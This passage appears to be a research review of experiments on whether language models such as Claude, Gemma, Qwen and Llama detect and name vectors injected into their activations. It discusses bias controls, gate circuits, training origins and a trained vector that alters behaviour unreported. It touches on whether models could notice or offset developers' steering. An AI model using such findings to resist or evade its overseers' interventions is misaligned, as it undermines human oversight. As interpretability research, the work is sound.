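The same result is evidence against the worry that models see through steering. The model didn't notice the steering, which changed the evidence it used to decide whether a word was its own. A model that guards against interference by comparing its output with its earlier intentions has no protection against a vector that alters those intentions too. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, and steering at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts had no effect. If the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, a model that can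 report an injected thought may still be unable to disown a steered answer.

### Raising and lowering a representation on request

To compensate for steering, a model would have to reduce something in its own activations. Lindsey's last experiment tests a related ability without injecting anything. He asked models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with the vector for that word.

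Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about it had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Positive or negative statements that merely mentioned the word, such as that aquariums do or do not exist, produced much smaller differences or none. In the Claude 3 models, the stronger representation persisted through the final layer, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded to its ordinary level by then and had essentially no influence on the output.

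But when Lindsey told the models not to think about the word, most still represented it more strongly than words nobody had mentioned. A model that tried to offset a vector this way might therefore strengthen the concept. The experiment also doesn't test whether models can suppress an injected vector, which would be added again at every token.

### The tests on newer Claude models

The rates above are from October 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since. In July 2026, it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes a variant of the injected-thought test, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

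The work uses a method that finds a J-lens vector for each word in the vocabulary. This is the direction in the residual stream that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. The researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted, and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. Without injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected the J-lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", across the user's message, the model named that word in most trials. The word did not appear earlier in the reply.

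The figure of over 50% measures identification, so it can't be compared with the 20% detection rate from nine months earlier. The researchers supplied the "yes" themselves and the model had only to fill in the name. The "elephant" answer shows that it will do so even when nothing is there.

The researchers also tested which vectors a model can name. They made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for only 6% or 7% of the concept vector's variance, and a remainder. After they rescaled both parts to the same size, the J-lens part led the model to name the concept almost as often as a pure J-lens vector did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. When they also kept the remainder from re-creating the J-lens part in later layers, its effect almost disappeared.

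A steering vector could therefore be hard to name because little of it lies along directions that the model can put into words. That would depend on how the developer built the vector. A vector for a disposition, unlike one for "lightning", may have no single corresponding word.

The same work repeats the test of control by telling models to think about something, or to ignore it, while copying a passage. When the instructions did not mention the concept, it almost never appeared among the J-lens directions. When models were told to focus on it, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. When they were told to ignore it, it appeared much less often, but still more often than when it was not mentioned. "Don't think about" worked less well than "ignore". Newer models thus show the same imperfect suppression that Lindsey found.

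The researchers also report that instructions of this kind changed only the J-lens part of a representation. If the same limit applies to an injected vector, a model that had noticed and named the vector could deliberately reduce only the small part it can verbalise. The remaining 93% or so would stay in the residual stream and might still influence behaviour.

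## Controls that test whether a "yes" reflects detection

In Lindsey's control trials, Claude rarely claims to detect an injected thought when there is none. But adding a vector might push a model toward "yes" on many questions that it normally answers with "no", including "Do you detect an injected thought?", and these trials don't test for that. The model would then say "yes" on steered trials and "no" on control trials without detecting anything about its own internal state.

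### How a "yes" could arise without detection

A model that has to answer YES or NO gives each word a score, called a logit. Its choice depends on the gap between the two:

L = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If YES and NO are the only possible answers, the probability of YES is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. A gap of 0 gives YES a probability of 50%, and a gap of −5 gives it less than 1%.

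Suppose the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is −5 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for "Is the Earth flat?", because the model is more certain about the Earth. A vector then adds 6 to both differences. The model now claims to detect a thought 73% of the time but calls the Earth flat only 0.2% of the time. The vector shifted both differences equally, but someone who only counted answers would conclude that it affects just the question about the model itself.

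The vector could also weaken the model's preferences, shrinking every gap toward zero. Halving a gap of −12 gives −6, which is again a move of 6 toward YES. Questions that the model normally answers with a confident YES can distinguish the two effects, because a general push toward YES would raise its confidence on them, while a shrinking gap would lower it.

Neither effect explains how a model names the right concept, but a vector that stays active during the answer could explain it, because the vector makes the word for that concept likely to come next.

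### Unrelated questions

When Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", the rate of "yes" answers did not rise. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Lederman and Mahowald, repeated this control on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model was asked 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, with 750 steered trials per question. On most questions that a model answered with "no" when unsteered, the rate of "yes" stayed below 3%. The two exceptions were whether Qwen has a special interest in fruits, which it answered with "yes" in 22.7% of trials, and whether snakes have eyelids, which Llama answered with "yes" in 11.2%.

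Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that such controls count answers, which can hide a large shift in the logits, as in the flat-Earth example. Sridharan instead measured the logit gap in 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. Each model's "introspection score" compares how far injection moved the gap on the detection question with how far it moved the gap on factual questions. The average score was 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16).

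The models in that average had very different scores. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The narrow interval can't be applied to models in general, because an interval for the average model would extend about 1 in each direction even if the other ten models had all scored exactly zero.

Sridharan's data also suggest a problem with the score. The further a question's gap was from zero without steering, the more the vector moved it back toward zero, which is consistent with steering weakening the model's preferences. A question with a large initial gap will therefore move further than one with a small gap, whatever the question is about. If a vector halves both gaps in the earlier example, the detection question moves by 2.5 and the factual question by 6, for a score of −3.5. A real detection signal worth 3.5 would then bring the score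 to zero and be missed. It would be fairer to compare the detection question with factual questions that start from the same gap.

A shrinking gap between YES and NO can explain a rise in YES answers only up to an even split. With injection at layer 30, Qwen3-235B claimed a detection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, averaged over injection strengths. A model whose preferences had merely weakened should seldom claim detection that often, although the rate is only slightly more than half and these were free answers rather than a forced choice.

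Sridharan reversed the questions to test the two explanations against each other. The detection question became "Was this a control trial?", whose correct answer under injection is NO, and the new factual questions had an obvious answer of YES. In Qwen-235B, answers to both kinds of question moved toward NO, as expected if injection weakens preferences. In Mistral-123B, answers moved toward NO on the detection question and toward YES on the factual questions, as might happen if the model detects injections. Qwen-14B moved the other way on both, so injection made it more likely to answer that there had been no injection.

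The same objection arose in work on Llama 3.1 8B. The first version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reported that this small model detected and named the injected concept in 20% of trials at its best setting, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1, but in only 3.3% on average over all settings. A later version adds factual questions, such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", and measures the logit gap on each. Hahami and colleagues now conclude that a general shift in the logits can fully explain the model's apparent success on yes-or-no questions.

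### Questions closer to the original

A question about penguins leaves out the researcher, the access to the network and the 50% chance of an intervention that come with a question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote control questions that keep most of this setting. They steered the model and showed it a conversation in which a researcher asks another model about injected thoughts, then asked whether the other model had received one. The steered model has no evidence about that, so it should say "no".

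At many layers, the steered models reported an injection in another model about as often as in themselves, so most "yes" answers at those layers probably reflect a bias toward "yes" that this kind of prompt brings out. For Qwen3-235B, the difference between the two rates was clearest with injection at layers 20 to 35 and at strengths 5 and 6, and Lederman and Mahowald focused their later analysis on those settings.

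Even at these layers, Qwen affirmed plainly false claims. With injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, after a prompt in which the researcher claimed to be able to turn that feeling on. It also said in 16% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Its detection rates for injected thoughts were higher, at roughly 30% to 60%, so a tendency to affirm false claims accounts for some of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

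Lederman and Mahowald see the remaining difference as evidence of some real access to internal states, but they also note that the model more readily affirms plausible claims. The claim that a model has an injected thought is more plausible than the claim that a cow has one. If Qwen's unsteered gap was smaller for the more plausible claim, an equal push toward "yes" on both would produce more "yes" answers to that claim even without detection.

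Their best reply uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, turning activations into word probabilities, to the residual stream at each layer. In trials where the model eventually denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its unsteered level, a shift in L of about 2 to 7. On the unrelated questions, the ratio stayed at or below its unsteered level at most layers. A general push toward "yes" should have raised the ratio on both kinds of question, and so should weakened preferences, since the model normally answers the unrelated questions with "no". This is evidence against both explanations in two large models, although the logit lens gives only a rough reading of middle layers and the unrelated questions did not mention injection.

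Lederman and Mahowald have withdrawn a stronger claim from an earlier version of their paper, that the difference between a model's answers about itself and about another model is evidence that it reads its own state directly. The prompt about the other model was much longer. When they put the question about Qwen itself into a prompt of similar length, its detection rate at the early layers dropped to about the rate for the other model. A short prompt about another model produced many more false claims than the long one, though often still significantly fewer than the original question. So some of the apparent specificity of these layers came from the wording of the prompts.

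### Tasks that a push toward "yes" can't solve

An experimenter can avoid the bias by asking a question that "yes" doesn't answer. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of ten sentences and injected a vector only at the tokens of one of them. They then wrote the start of the model's answer, saying that it had detected an injected thought and stopping just before the sentence number, and compared the logits of the numbers from 1 to 10. A general push toward "yes" does not favour the right number, and guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

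The model did far better than chance when the injection was in the earliest layers. With some vectors, such as "Illusions" at layer 1, it picked the right sentence in all 50 trials. At layers 11 to 20, it performed at or below chance. It could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, but only when the injection was in an early layer.

The first version of the paper reports a different result on strength, with the model classifying an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, and doing better with deeper injections. But the 70% comes from a single setting with strength 9, for which the right answer is always "moderate", so a model that tends to say "moderate" would do well without detecting anything. The average over all settings was 18%, which is below chance. Comparing two sentences is a better test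 because the right answer varies from trial to trial.

The location result is the clearest sign that something in this small model responds to the injection itself, but it is less clear that the model registers an intervention. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to the altered sentence after an injection at layer 2. The model may simply give the number of whichever sentence attracts the most attention. Hahami and colleagues accept much of this interpretation, and attribute the ability to general-purpose mechanisms rather than a special circuit for introspection.

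In this task, the experimenter has already told the model that an injection took place, and the model can also compare the altered sentence with nine unaltered ones. Ordinary steering would not allow this comparison, because a developer who steers at every token of an answer leaves no unaltered part of it to compare with.

### An anomaly without a name

The evidence that models identify what they detect is even weaker. Sridharan told models that they might have received a thought about one word, such as "oceans", and asked whether they had. The injected vector was for that word in some trials and for a very different concept, such as "masquerades", in others. None of the 14 models moved significantly more toward YES when the vector matched the word in the question.

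This result is evidence that the model does not identify the content of a disturbance, but it is consistent with the model detecting one. Sridharan takes it as evidence against introspection, while Lederman and Mahowald defend what they call a content-agnostic interpretation, in which the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. When the guess is correct, it is usually because the vector has made that word more likely.

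They base this on 61,575 trials with Qwen and 26,272 with Llama, using 821 concepts. With injection at layer 30, 31.7% of Llama's coherent answers contained a claim of detection, and 12.9% named the right concept. The failed replication on LessWrong used the same Llama model. Steering strength may explain the different result, since Lederman and Mahowald saw much less detection at strengths from 3 to 6 than from 7 to 10.

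When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, or 75%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Similarly, some Claude models answered "apple" or "elephant" when Lindsey had injected nothing. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as one would expect of a model that falls back on a typical noun. "Apple" is typical for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so Llama's "apple" guesses remain unexplained.

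Part of this evidence follows from the grading. The grader was told to accept any answer in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as one about weather for "lightning". Near misses were therefore counted as correct, which would make the remaining wrong guesses look unrelated. The grading doesn't as easily explain why "apple" dominates.

In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This increased correct naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, detection rose by at most 11 percentage points and naming by at most 18. Without an injection, neither model claimed a detection when its reply contained the odd word, so the word alone did not produce a "yes".

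Qwen often committed to "yes" in its first word, before naming a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the vector was injected at layer 20 and about 43 when it was injected at layer 35. This is consistent with the model starting from a default guess and abandoning it only if the vector influences it strongly enough.

If the steering vector produces the concept's name, the model should name the concept correctly less often when steering stops before the answer begins. Lederman and Mahowald found this in Qwen for injections at layers 50 to 90, while detection hardly changed. But for injections at layers 20 to 40, they found no significant drop in how often the model mentioned the concept. That range includes the layers where the model's "yes" is most specific to the question about injected thoughts. Continued steering therefore explains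 the correct names best at layers where detection is doubtful.

Theia Pearson-Vogel, who posts as vgel, makes a related objection in the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*. Sridharan left the vector on while the model answered, which adds noise to the logits and makes the concept's name more likely. Pearson-Vogel's own experiments apply the vector only to an earlier part of the conversation and turn it off before the question. The model still identifies the concept, which it can only do from what the network stored about those earlier tokens. This rules out the vector acting directly on the answer, but it doesn't show that the model recognises an injection. A stored trace of "bread" could make the word more likely later, just as an earlier sentence about bread would.

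If the content-agnostic account is right, a model could report that something is wrong or become more careful, but this kind of detection would not give it the direction it needs to compensate.

### Injected vectors and strange prompts

A real anomaly signal could still respond to things other than steering. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual in every trial with an injection. To separate injection from unusual state, they added a "gaslight" condition. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept, but they leave its activations unaltered.

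Singh and colleagues used 32 concepts, with 500 gaslight trials and 250 steered trials for each. When the models could report only an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false positives on ordinary trials, but they also frequently reported an injection on gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that the prompt had manipulated the model. Llama performed near chance and chose injection disproportionately often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the original test and failed the three-answer test. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection.

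A "yes" on a gaslight trial is a false positive because nobody altered the activations. A model told to obsess over bread does have an unusual amount of "bread" in its activations, so a defender of Lindsey could argue that "injection" is an understandable choice when only two answers are available. That defense fails once the third answer is offered, because the model could see the cause in the prompt. A deployed model receives strange prompts far more often than an experimental one, so its "yes" would be weak evidence that anyone had steered it.

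Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to separate the two cases. These results show that Lindsey's design can't by itself rule out a bias or a general sense of strangeness as the source of a model's reports. They don't establish that either explains Opus 4.1's reports, because neither Singh and colleagues nor Sridharan tested Claude. Evidence from inside the network may help rule them out. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single internal direction explains detection.

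Singh and colleagues also weaken the evidence from Ji-An and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B can learn to label sentences by its own activations along a chosen direction. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels used to define the direction, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For directions defined without labels, a simple classifier given only the input words' initial vectors did as well as the model. The model may therefore have sorted the sentences by their content rather than by detecting its own activations.

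### Controls for future tests

A claim that an untrained model detects steering would be much more convincing if it passed the following tests.

- Unsteered trials should be numerous. Lederman and Mahowald had no false positives in 30 trials with Qwen, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.
- The unrelated questions should start from the same gap between YES and NO as the detection question, have the same setting and length, and include some with the answer "yes". The researcher should compare logits as well as answers.
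- The effect should survive when "no" is the answer that reports an injection.
- The vector should be off before the model processes the question, particularly if the claim includes naming the concept.
- Strange prompts with no injection should not produce the same report, and the model should have the option to blame the prompt.
- On tasks about location or strength, the same injection should not sway an unrelated choice. If a model also picks the altered sentence when asked which one is best written, it may be responding only to the sentence's prominence.
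- The researcher should choose the layer, strength and prompt on one set of concepts and report results on another. Wording matters a great deal, and vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, describe the ability itself as latent and dependent on the prompt. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect steering, and a success with the best of many prompts and settings overstates how often it does.

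## Evidence from inside the network on how detection works

A "yes" that comes from bias looks the same in a transcript as one that comes from detection, but the network should compute them differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, published in March 2026, traces the computation in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. The researchers asked the model Lindsey's question about injected thoughts while adding concept vectors at layer 37 with α = 4, and ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts.

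Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 38% of these trials and in none of the control trials. The rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts and zero for 63. Gemma did well with vivid, concrete concepts such as garlic and scorpions but never detected irony, karma or silk. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, so one model's results do not reliably predict which vectors another will detect. When the "irony" vector was injected, Gemma denied any injection but then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. The vector apparently influenced the answer even though Gemma did not detect it.

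The false-positive rate stayed at zero under several changes to the prompt. Gemma still detected injections at a moderate rate when it was told that only 20% of trials had one, or when it was offered a chance to talk about any concept it chose. It also did so when the prompt penalised any mention of a concept, so it was probably not reporting injections as an excuse to bring the concept up.

But the prompt did have to describe the experiment. When the researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, correct detections became rarer and false ones more common. The trial number also mattered, since the rate of zero false detections applies to prompts labelled "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", while "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

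### From the injected vector to the answer

The researchers tested which parts of the network are needed for detection by replacing the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time. In each steered run, they replaced the block's output with its average from unsteered runs. Replacing the attention output of any single layer barely changed the detection rate. Replacing the feed-forward output of layer 45 reduced it from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop from any single replacement.

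They then examined the feed-forward networks with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates a feed-forward network using a very large number of simple units called features. Each feature responds to one kind of pattern, such as geological vocabulary, and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activity.

The researchers describe detection as an interaction between two kinds of features, gates and evidence carriers. Gates push the answer toward "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and many of them ordinarily respond to text that leads up to a "no". Evidence carriers become more active as an injection gets stronger, and what they add to the residual stream makes the gates less active.

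An injection of "bread", which Gemma detects 91% of the time, works roughly like this:

1. The question alone activates the gates, which are in layers 45 to 61. Without an injection, they would lead the model to answer "No".
2. At layer 37, the researchers add four times the "bread" vector to the residual stream.
3. From layer 38 onward, evidence carriers respond. Some relate to food. Others respond to many different injections and are normally active on things like informal interjections.
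4. Each carrier slightly reduces the input to the gates.
5. The strongest gate, in layer 45, receives the sum of these reductions and becomes much less active. "No" loses its lead, and the model begins its answer with "Yes".
6. Largely separate processing in later layers supplies the word "bread".

A simplified formula shows why many carriers are useful. Suppose a gate's activity is

g = 10 − 2(c₁ + c₂)

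where c₁ is the activity of a carrier that responds to a push toward "bread" and c₂ is the activity of one that responds to a push away from it. With no injection, both are 0 and g is 10. At α = 4, c₁ is 4 and g drops to 2. At α = −4, c₂ is 4 and g again drops to 2. The gate therefore becomes less active whichever way the vector points, although each carrier responds to only one direction. Gemma's real gates show this pattern, which may be why Lindsey's reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals.

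To test whether the gates cause the answers, the researchers reset 200 gates to their unsteered activity during steered runs, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their steered activity in runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore account for much but not all of the effect.

There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential. Setting about 441,000 of them back to their unsteered activity gradually reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. For six example concepts, doing this roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate, as expected if the carriers normally suppress it. The gate stayed more active for concepts that Gemma seldom detects, such as "monuments". But across concepts, its activity correlated only weakly with the detection rate (−0.23), so a single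 gate's activity is a poor predictor of which concepts the model will detect.

Resetting the 200 features that push hardest toward "Yes" made no measurable difference. This is good evidence against a simple push toward "yes", since such a push would probably work through features like these.

A sceptic could still argue that injections disrupt a general tendency to answer "no", and that the gates are simply where this happens. If so, injections should also make the gates less active when the model answers a question about penguins. Lederman and Mahowald's logit lens results are some evidence against this explanation, but they come from other models.

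The circuit also doesn't show that Gemma recognises an intervention. Gemma3-27B was among the models that failed Singh and colleagues' test with three possible answers, which required distinguishing an injection from a prompt that told the model to obsess over a concept. A prompt to obsess over bread would presumably activate many of the same food-related carriers. The circuit seems to detect that something is out of place, but not where it came from.

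The mechanism also detects steering without compensating for it. Suppressing the gates changes the model's answer to a question but leaves the "bread" vector in the residual stream, where it can influence everything the model writes next.

### Why a single direction cannot explain detection

Perhaps some concept vectors happen to point along one direction that makes the model say "yes". To test this, the researchers split the 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They then subtracted the second group's average vector from the first group's. The resulting direction separates factual, concrete content from uncertain or ambiguous content, and it is nearly perpendicular to the direction associated with refusing requests.

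Any concept vector is the sum of a component along this direction and a remainder. Giving readily detected concepts the component of rarely detected ones reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. If only this component mattered, detection would have fallen to about 8.8%, the typical rate for rarely detected concepts. Swapping the remainder instead reduced detection to 44.4%. For rarely detected concepts, swapping the component raised detection from 8.8% to 34.2%, and swapping the remainder raised it to 32.8%. Both parts of the vector therefore carry similar amounts of information that the model uses.

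A second test uses opposite vectors. If the model said "yes" whenever a vector extended far enough along one direction d, it could detect at most one of A − B and B − A, because if one extends 5 units along d, the other extends −5. The researchers tried both vectors for 1,000 pairs of readily detected concepts, and the model detected both in 23.3% of pairs. For pairs of rarely detected concepts, it detected both in 3.2%. A single direction can't produce this result, but a set of carriers tuned to different directions can.

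Attempts to predict each concept's detection rate lead to the same conclusion. The vector's component along the average-difference direction explained 31% of the variation, and the best linear prediction from the whole vector explained 44%. Predictions from the activity of features in later layers explained 62%, so the later layers compute something about the injection that a linear prediction from the vector doesn't capture. Vector length had almost no predictive value. Models trained to detect steering may work differently, since Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that they rotate injected vectors toward one shared direction.

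### Where in training the ability arises

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of steered trials and 42% of unsteered ones, so its answers contained no information about the injection. Replacing the outputs of individual layers had no meaningful effect on its answers, and the gates responded much more weakly to injections than after post-training. The gate comparison is less reliable because the researchers examined both versions with a transcoder trained on the post-trained model, which may fit the earlier version less well. The layer-replacement tests don't depend on a transcoder, and their results are consistent with the gate comparison.

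To find out which stage of post-training matters, the researchers turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to imitate good answers. The next stage is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and increases

log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

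where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The model therefore learns from the contrast between two answers instead of from good answers alone.

The released checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning had a high false-positive rate and did not discriminate. False positives dropped to about zero after DPO, while moderate detection remained. The researchers then ran their own training experiments, mostly starting from the supervised checkpoint and using the same 5,000 pairs:

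| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
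| DPO on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning | +8.4 |

A negative number means the model claimed detections more often without an injection than with one. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers failed, even though DPO used the same answers. Another training objective that contrasts preferred and rejected answers worked about as well as DPO (+14.3), so DPO seems to work because of the contrast.

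The topic of the training data mattered much less. The models could still discriminate when the researchers left out any one type of data, and training only on multilingual prompts gave +14.9 points. The models evidently did not need examples about their own internal states. It remains unexplained why a general preference for better answers should produce a circuit that reacts to injected vectors.

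DPO is probably only part of the explanation for Gemma. Applying it to Gemma's base model gave +4.6 points at best, compared with +38.2 for the version Google released. Either other parts of Google's post-training must account for most of the difference, or DPO must work much better with Google's data and settings.

### How much detection the usual answers hide

Post-training also seems to suppress reports of detection. During it, models learn to refuse harmful requests, and many also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. Removing the activity associated with refusal from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which it also named the right concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false-positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

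These tests used α = 2 because the modified model became incoherent at higher strengths, so the starting point is 10.8% rather than the usual 38%. Four other models also improved. After subtracting false positives, the models' largest gains ranged from about 15 points for OLMo to 58 for Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size generally did not help. The gates still responded to injections in the modified Gemma, so refusal appears to be a separate obstacle to reporting.

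Because of the false positives, how strongly a "yes" indicates steering depends on how often trials are steered. If half of all trials are steered, a "yes" from the modified model means a 90% chance of steering, but if only one in a hundred is, the chance is about 8%. A "no" from the modified model is more informative than one from the unmodified model at the same steering strength. When half of trials are steered, it lowers the probability of steering from 50% to 28%, compared with 47% for the unmodified model.

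The researchers also trained a single vector that stays in the network on every trial and helps the model report other vectors. On 100 concepts not used in its training, the vector raised detection by 74.7 points and correct reports that also named the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of this ability and that the trained vector makes it more likely to report what it detects. The pattern across injection layers stayed much the same, which supports this conclusion, but the training used examples of the exact answers that the test rewards.

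The trained vector that improved detection made Gemma worse on other tests of self-knowledge. When a hint had changed its answer, Gemma's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 21.5% of the time on one benchmark, down from 37.5%, and 19.4% of the time on another, down from 44.6%. Its detection rate for text that someone else had written into its replies fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. The vector apparently made the model more assertive, and its answers on these tests were about half as long.

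The trained vector is itself a steering vector, and it is present in the control trials, where the model answers that it detects no injected thought. The researchers optimised the vector to produce this answer. A vector can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably without the model reporting it, at least if someone designs it that way.

### A signal that fades before the output

A model can also detect steering without its answer showing it, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then stopped steering and asked whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The model could detect the injection only from the intermediate results it had stored for the earlier tokens.

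The model's output barely changed when a vector was injected. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But applying the logit lens at each layer showed a clear difference inside the network. The vector was active in layers 21 to 42 of 64, and a signal appeared at about layer 48. In steered runs, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

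The output changed when the opening message included a document about introspection, which explained how information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. When this document was included, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Documents of similar length about gardening or the history of psychology helped much less when the prompt described the injection accurately, so the explanation itself seems to have mattered.

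The document's effect depends on the model. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% accuracy with it, counting steered and unsteered trials equally, but several unrelated documents worked about as well. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, mainly because the model reported a detection in 97% of unsteered trials. Using such a document to elicit honest reports requires measuring false positives in the same model with the same prompt.

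Some of the effect in the 32-billion-parameter model is probably not specific to introspection. Injection barely changed the model's responses to questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With the document, it shifted the probability on the detection question by 39.1 points. Random vectors of the same length shifted the probability by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors across the same prompts.

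The model also seems unable to tell what kind of intervention took place. It did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had changed its weights. It often did better, with up to 84% accuracy, when they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The model could answer that question without detecting an intervention, though, because an injected concept that persists in the stored results is salient.

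Some information about the concept survived. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer with the logit lens. Perfect identification would transfer 3.17 bits, and guessing would transfer none. The best prompt achieved 1.66 bits, with "programming" correct 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, while "cats" and "bread" were never correct. Because the model answered with a number, a tendency to say the concept's name could not have produced the correct answers. This result is a problem for a purely content-agnostic account of what the network stores. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a concept can persist and guide the choice without the model recognising it as injected.

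Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried a vector that represents a disposition instead of a topic, taken from the difference between the original model and a version that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Injecting it raised "yes" by an average of 2.0 points for detection questions and 16.6 points for questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They therefore do not count this as detection. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that results for words like "bread" may not carry over to vectors for behaviour.

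The signal could fade because of features like Gemma's gates, which extend almost to the last layer, or for another reason, such as a lack of pretraining text in which an AI system correctly reports on its internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested these explanations. In either case, a monitor that reads the middle and late layers might reveal detection that the model's answers don't show.

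### Attention heads in three smaller models

The Gemma circuit consists mainly of feed-forward features, and no single attention head was important for it. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, each of which copies information from earlier tokens it selects. By contrast, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a circuit made of attention heads in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-12B in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*.

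In their September 2026 study, Zou and colleagues show the model ten labelled words and add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They score the first token it would produce, so they don't need another model to grade the answers. As in Hahami and colleagues' test with ten sentences, a general push toward "yes" doesn't help the model choose the right label. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the three models gave the right label in 54%, 44% and 66% of steered trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the labels. They wrongly named a word in 11%, 37% and 12% of unsteered trials.

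These accuracies are for favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests. They also injected them very early in the network, at three to six times the length of the original activation, which leaves little of the original word at that position. However, when they wrote the concept's word at that position instead, accuracy was about 1% to 11%, so the models were not just picking out the oddest word.

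In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers strongly influence whether the model reports an injection at all. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads. Restoring their unsteered outputs in steered runs raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Copying their steered outputs into unsteered runs made all three models report injections that were not there.

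One or two heads in a later layer, called router heads, help select which word the model names. Zou and colleagues gave the gate heads outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads outputs from an injection at another. The model named the word from the router heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their unsteered outputs, the models usually answered "none", even if the router heads' outputs encoded a location.

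The word "gate" means different things in the two circuits. In Gemma3-27B, gates are feed-forward features that produce a "No" and must become less active before the model can report an injection. In the other circuit, gate heads are attention heads whose response to the injection makes a report more likely, so they function more like evidence carriers.

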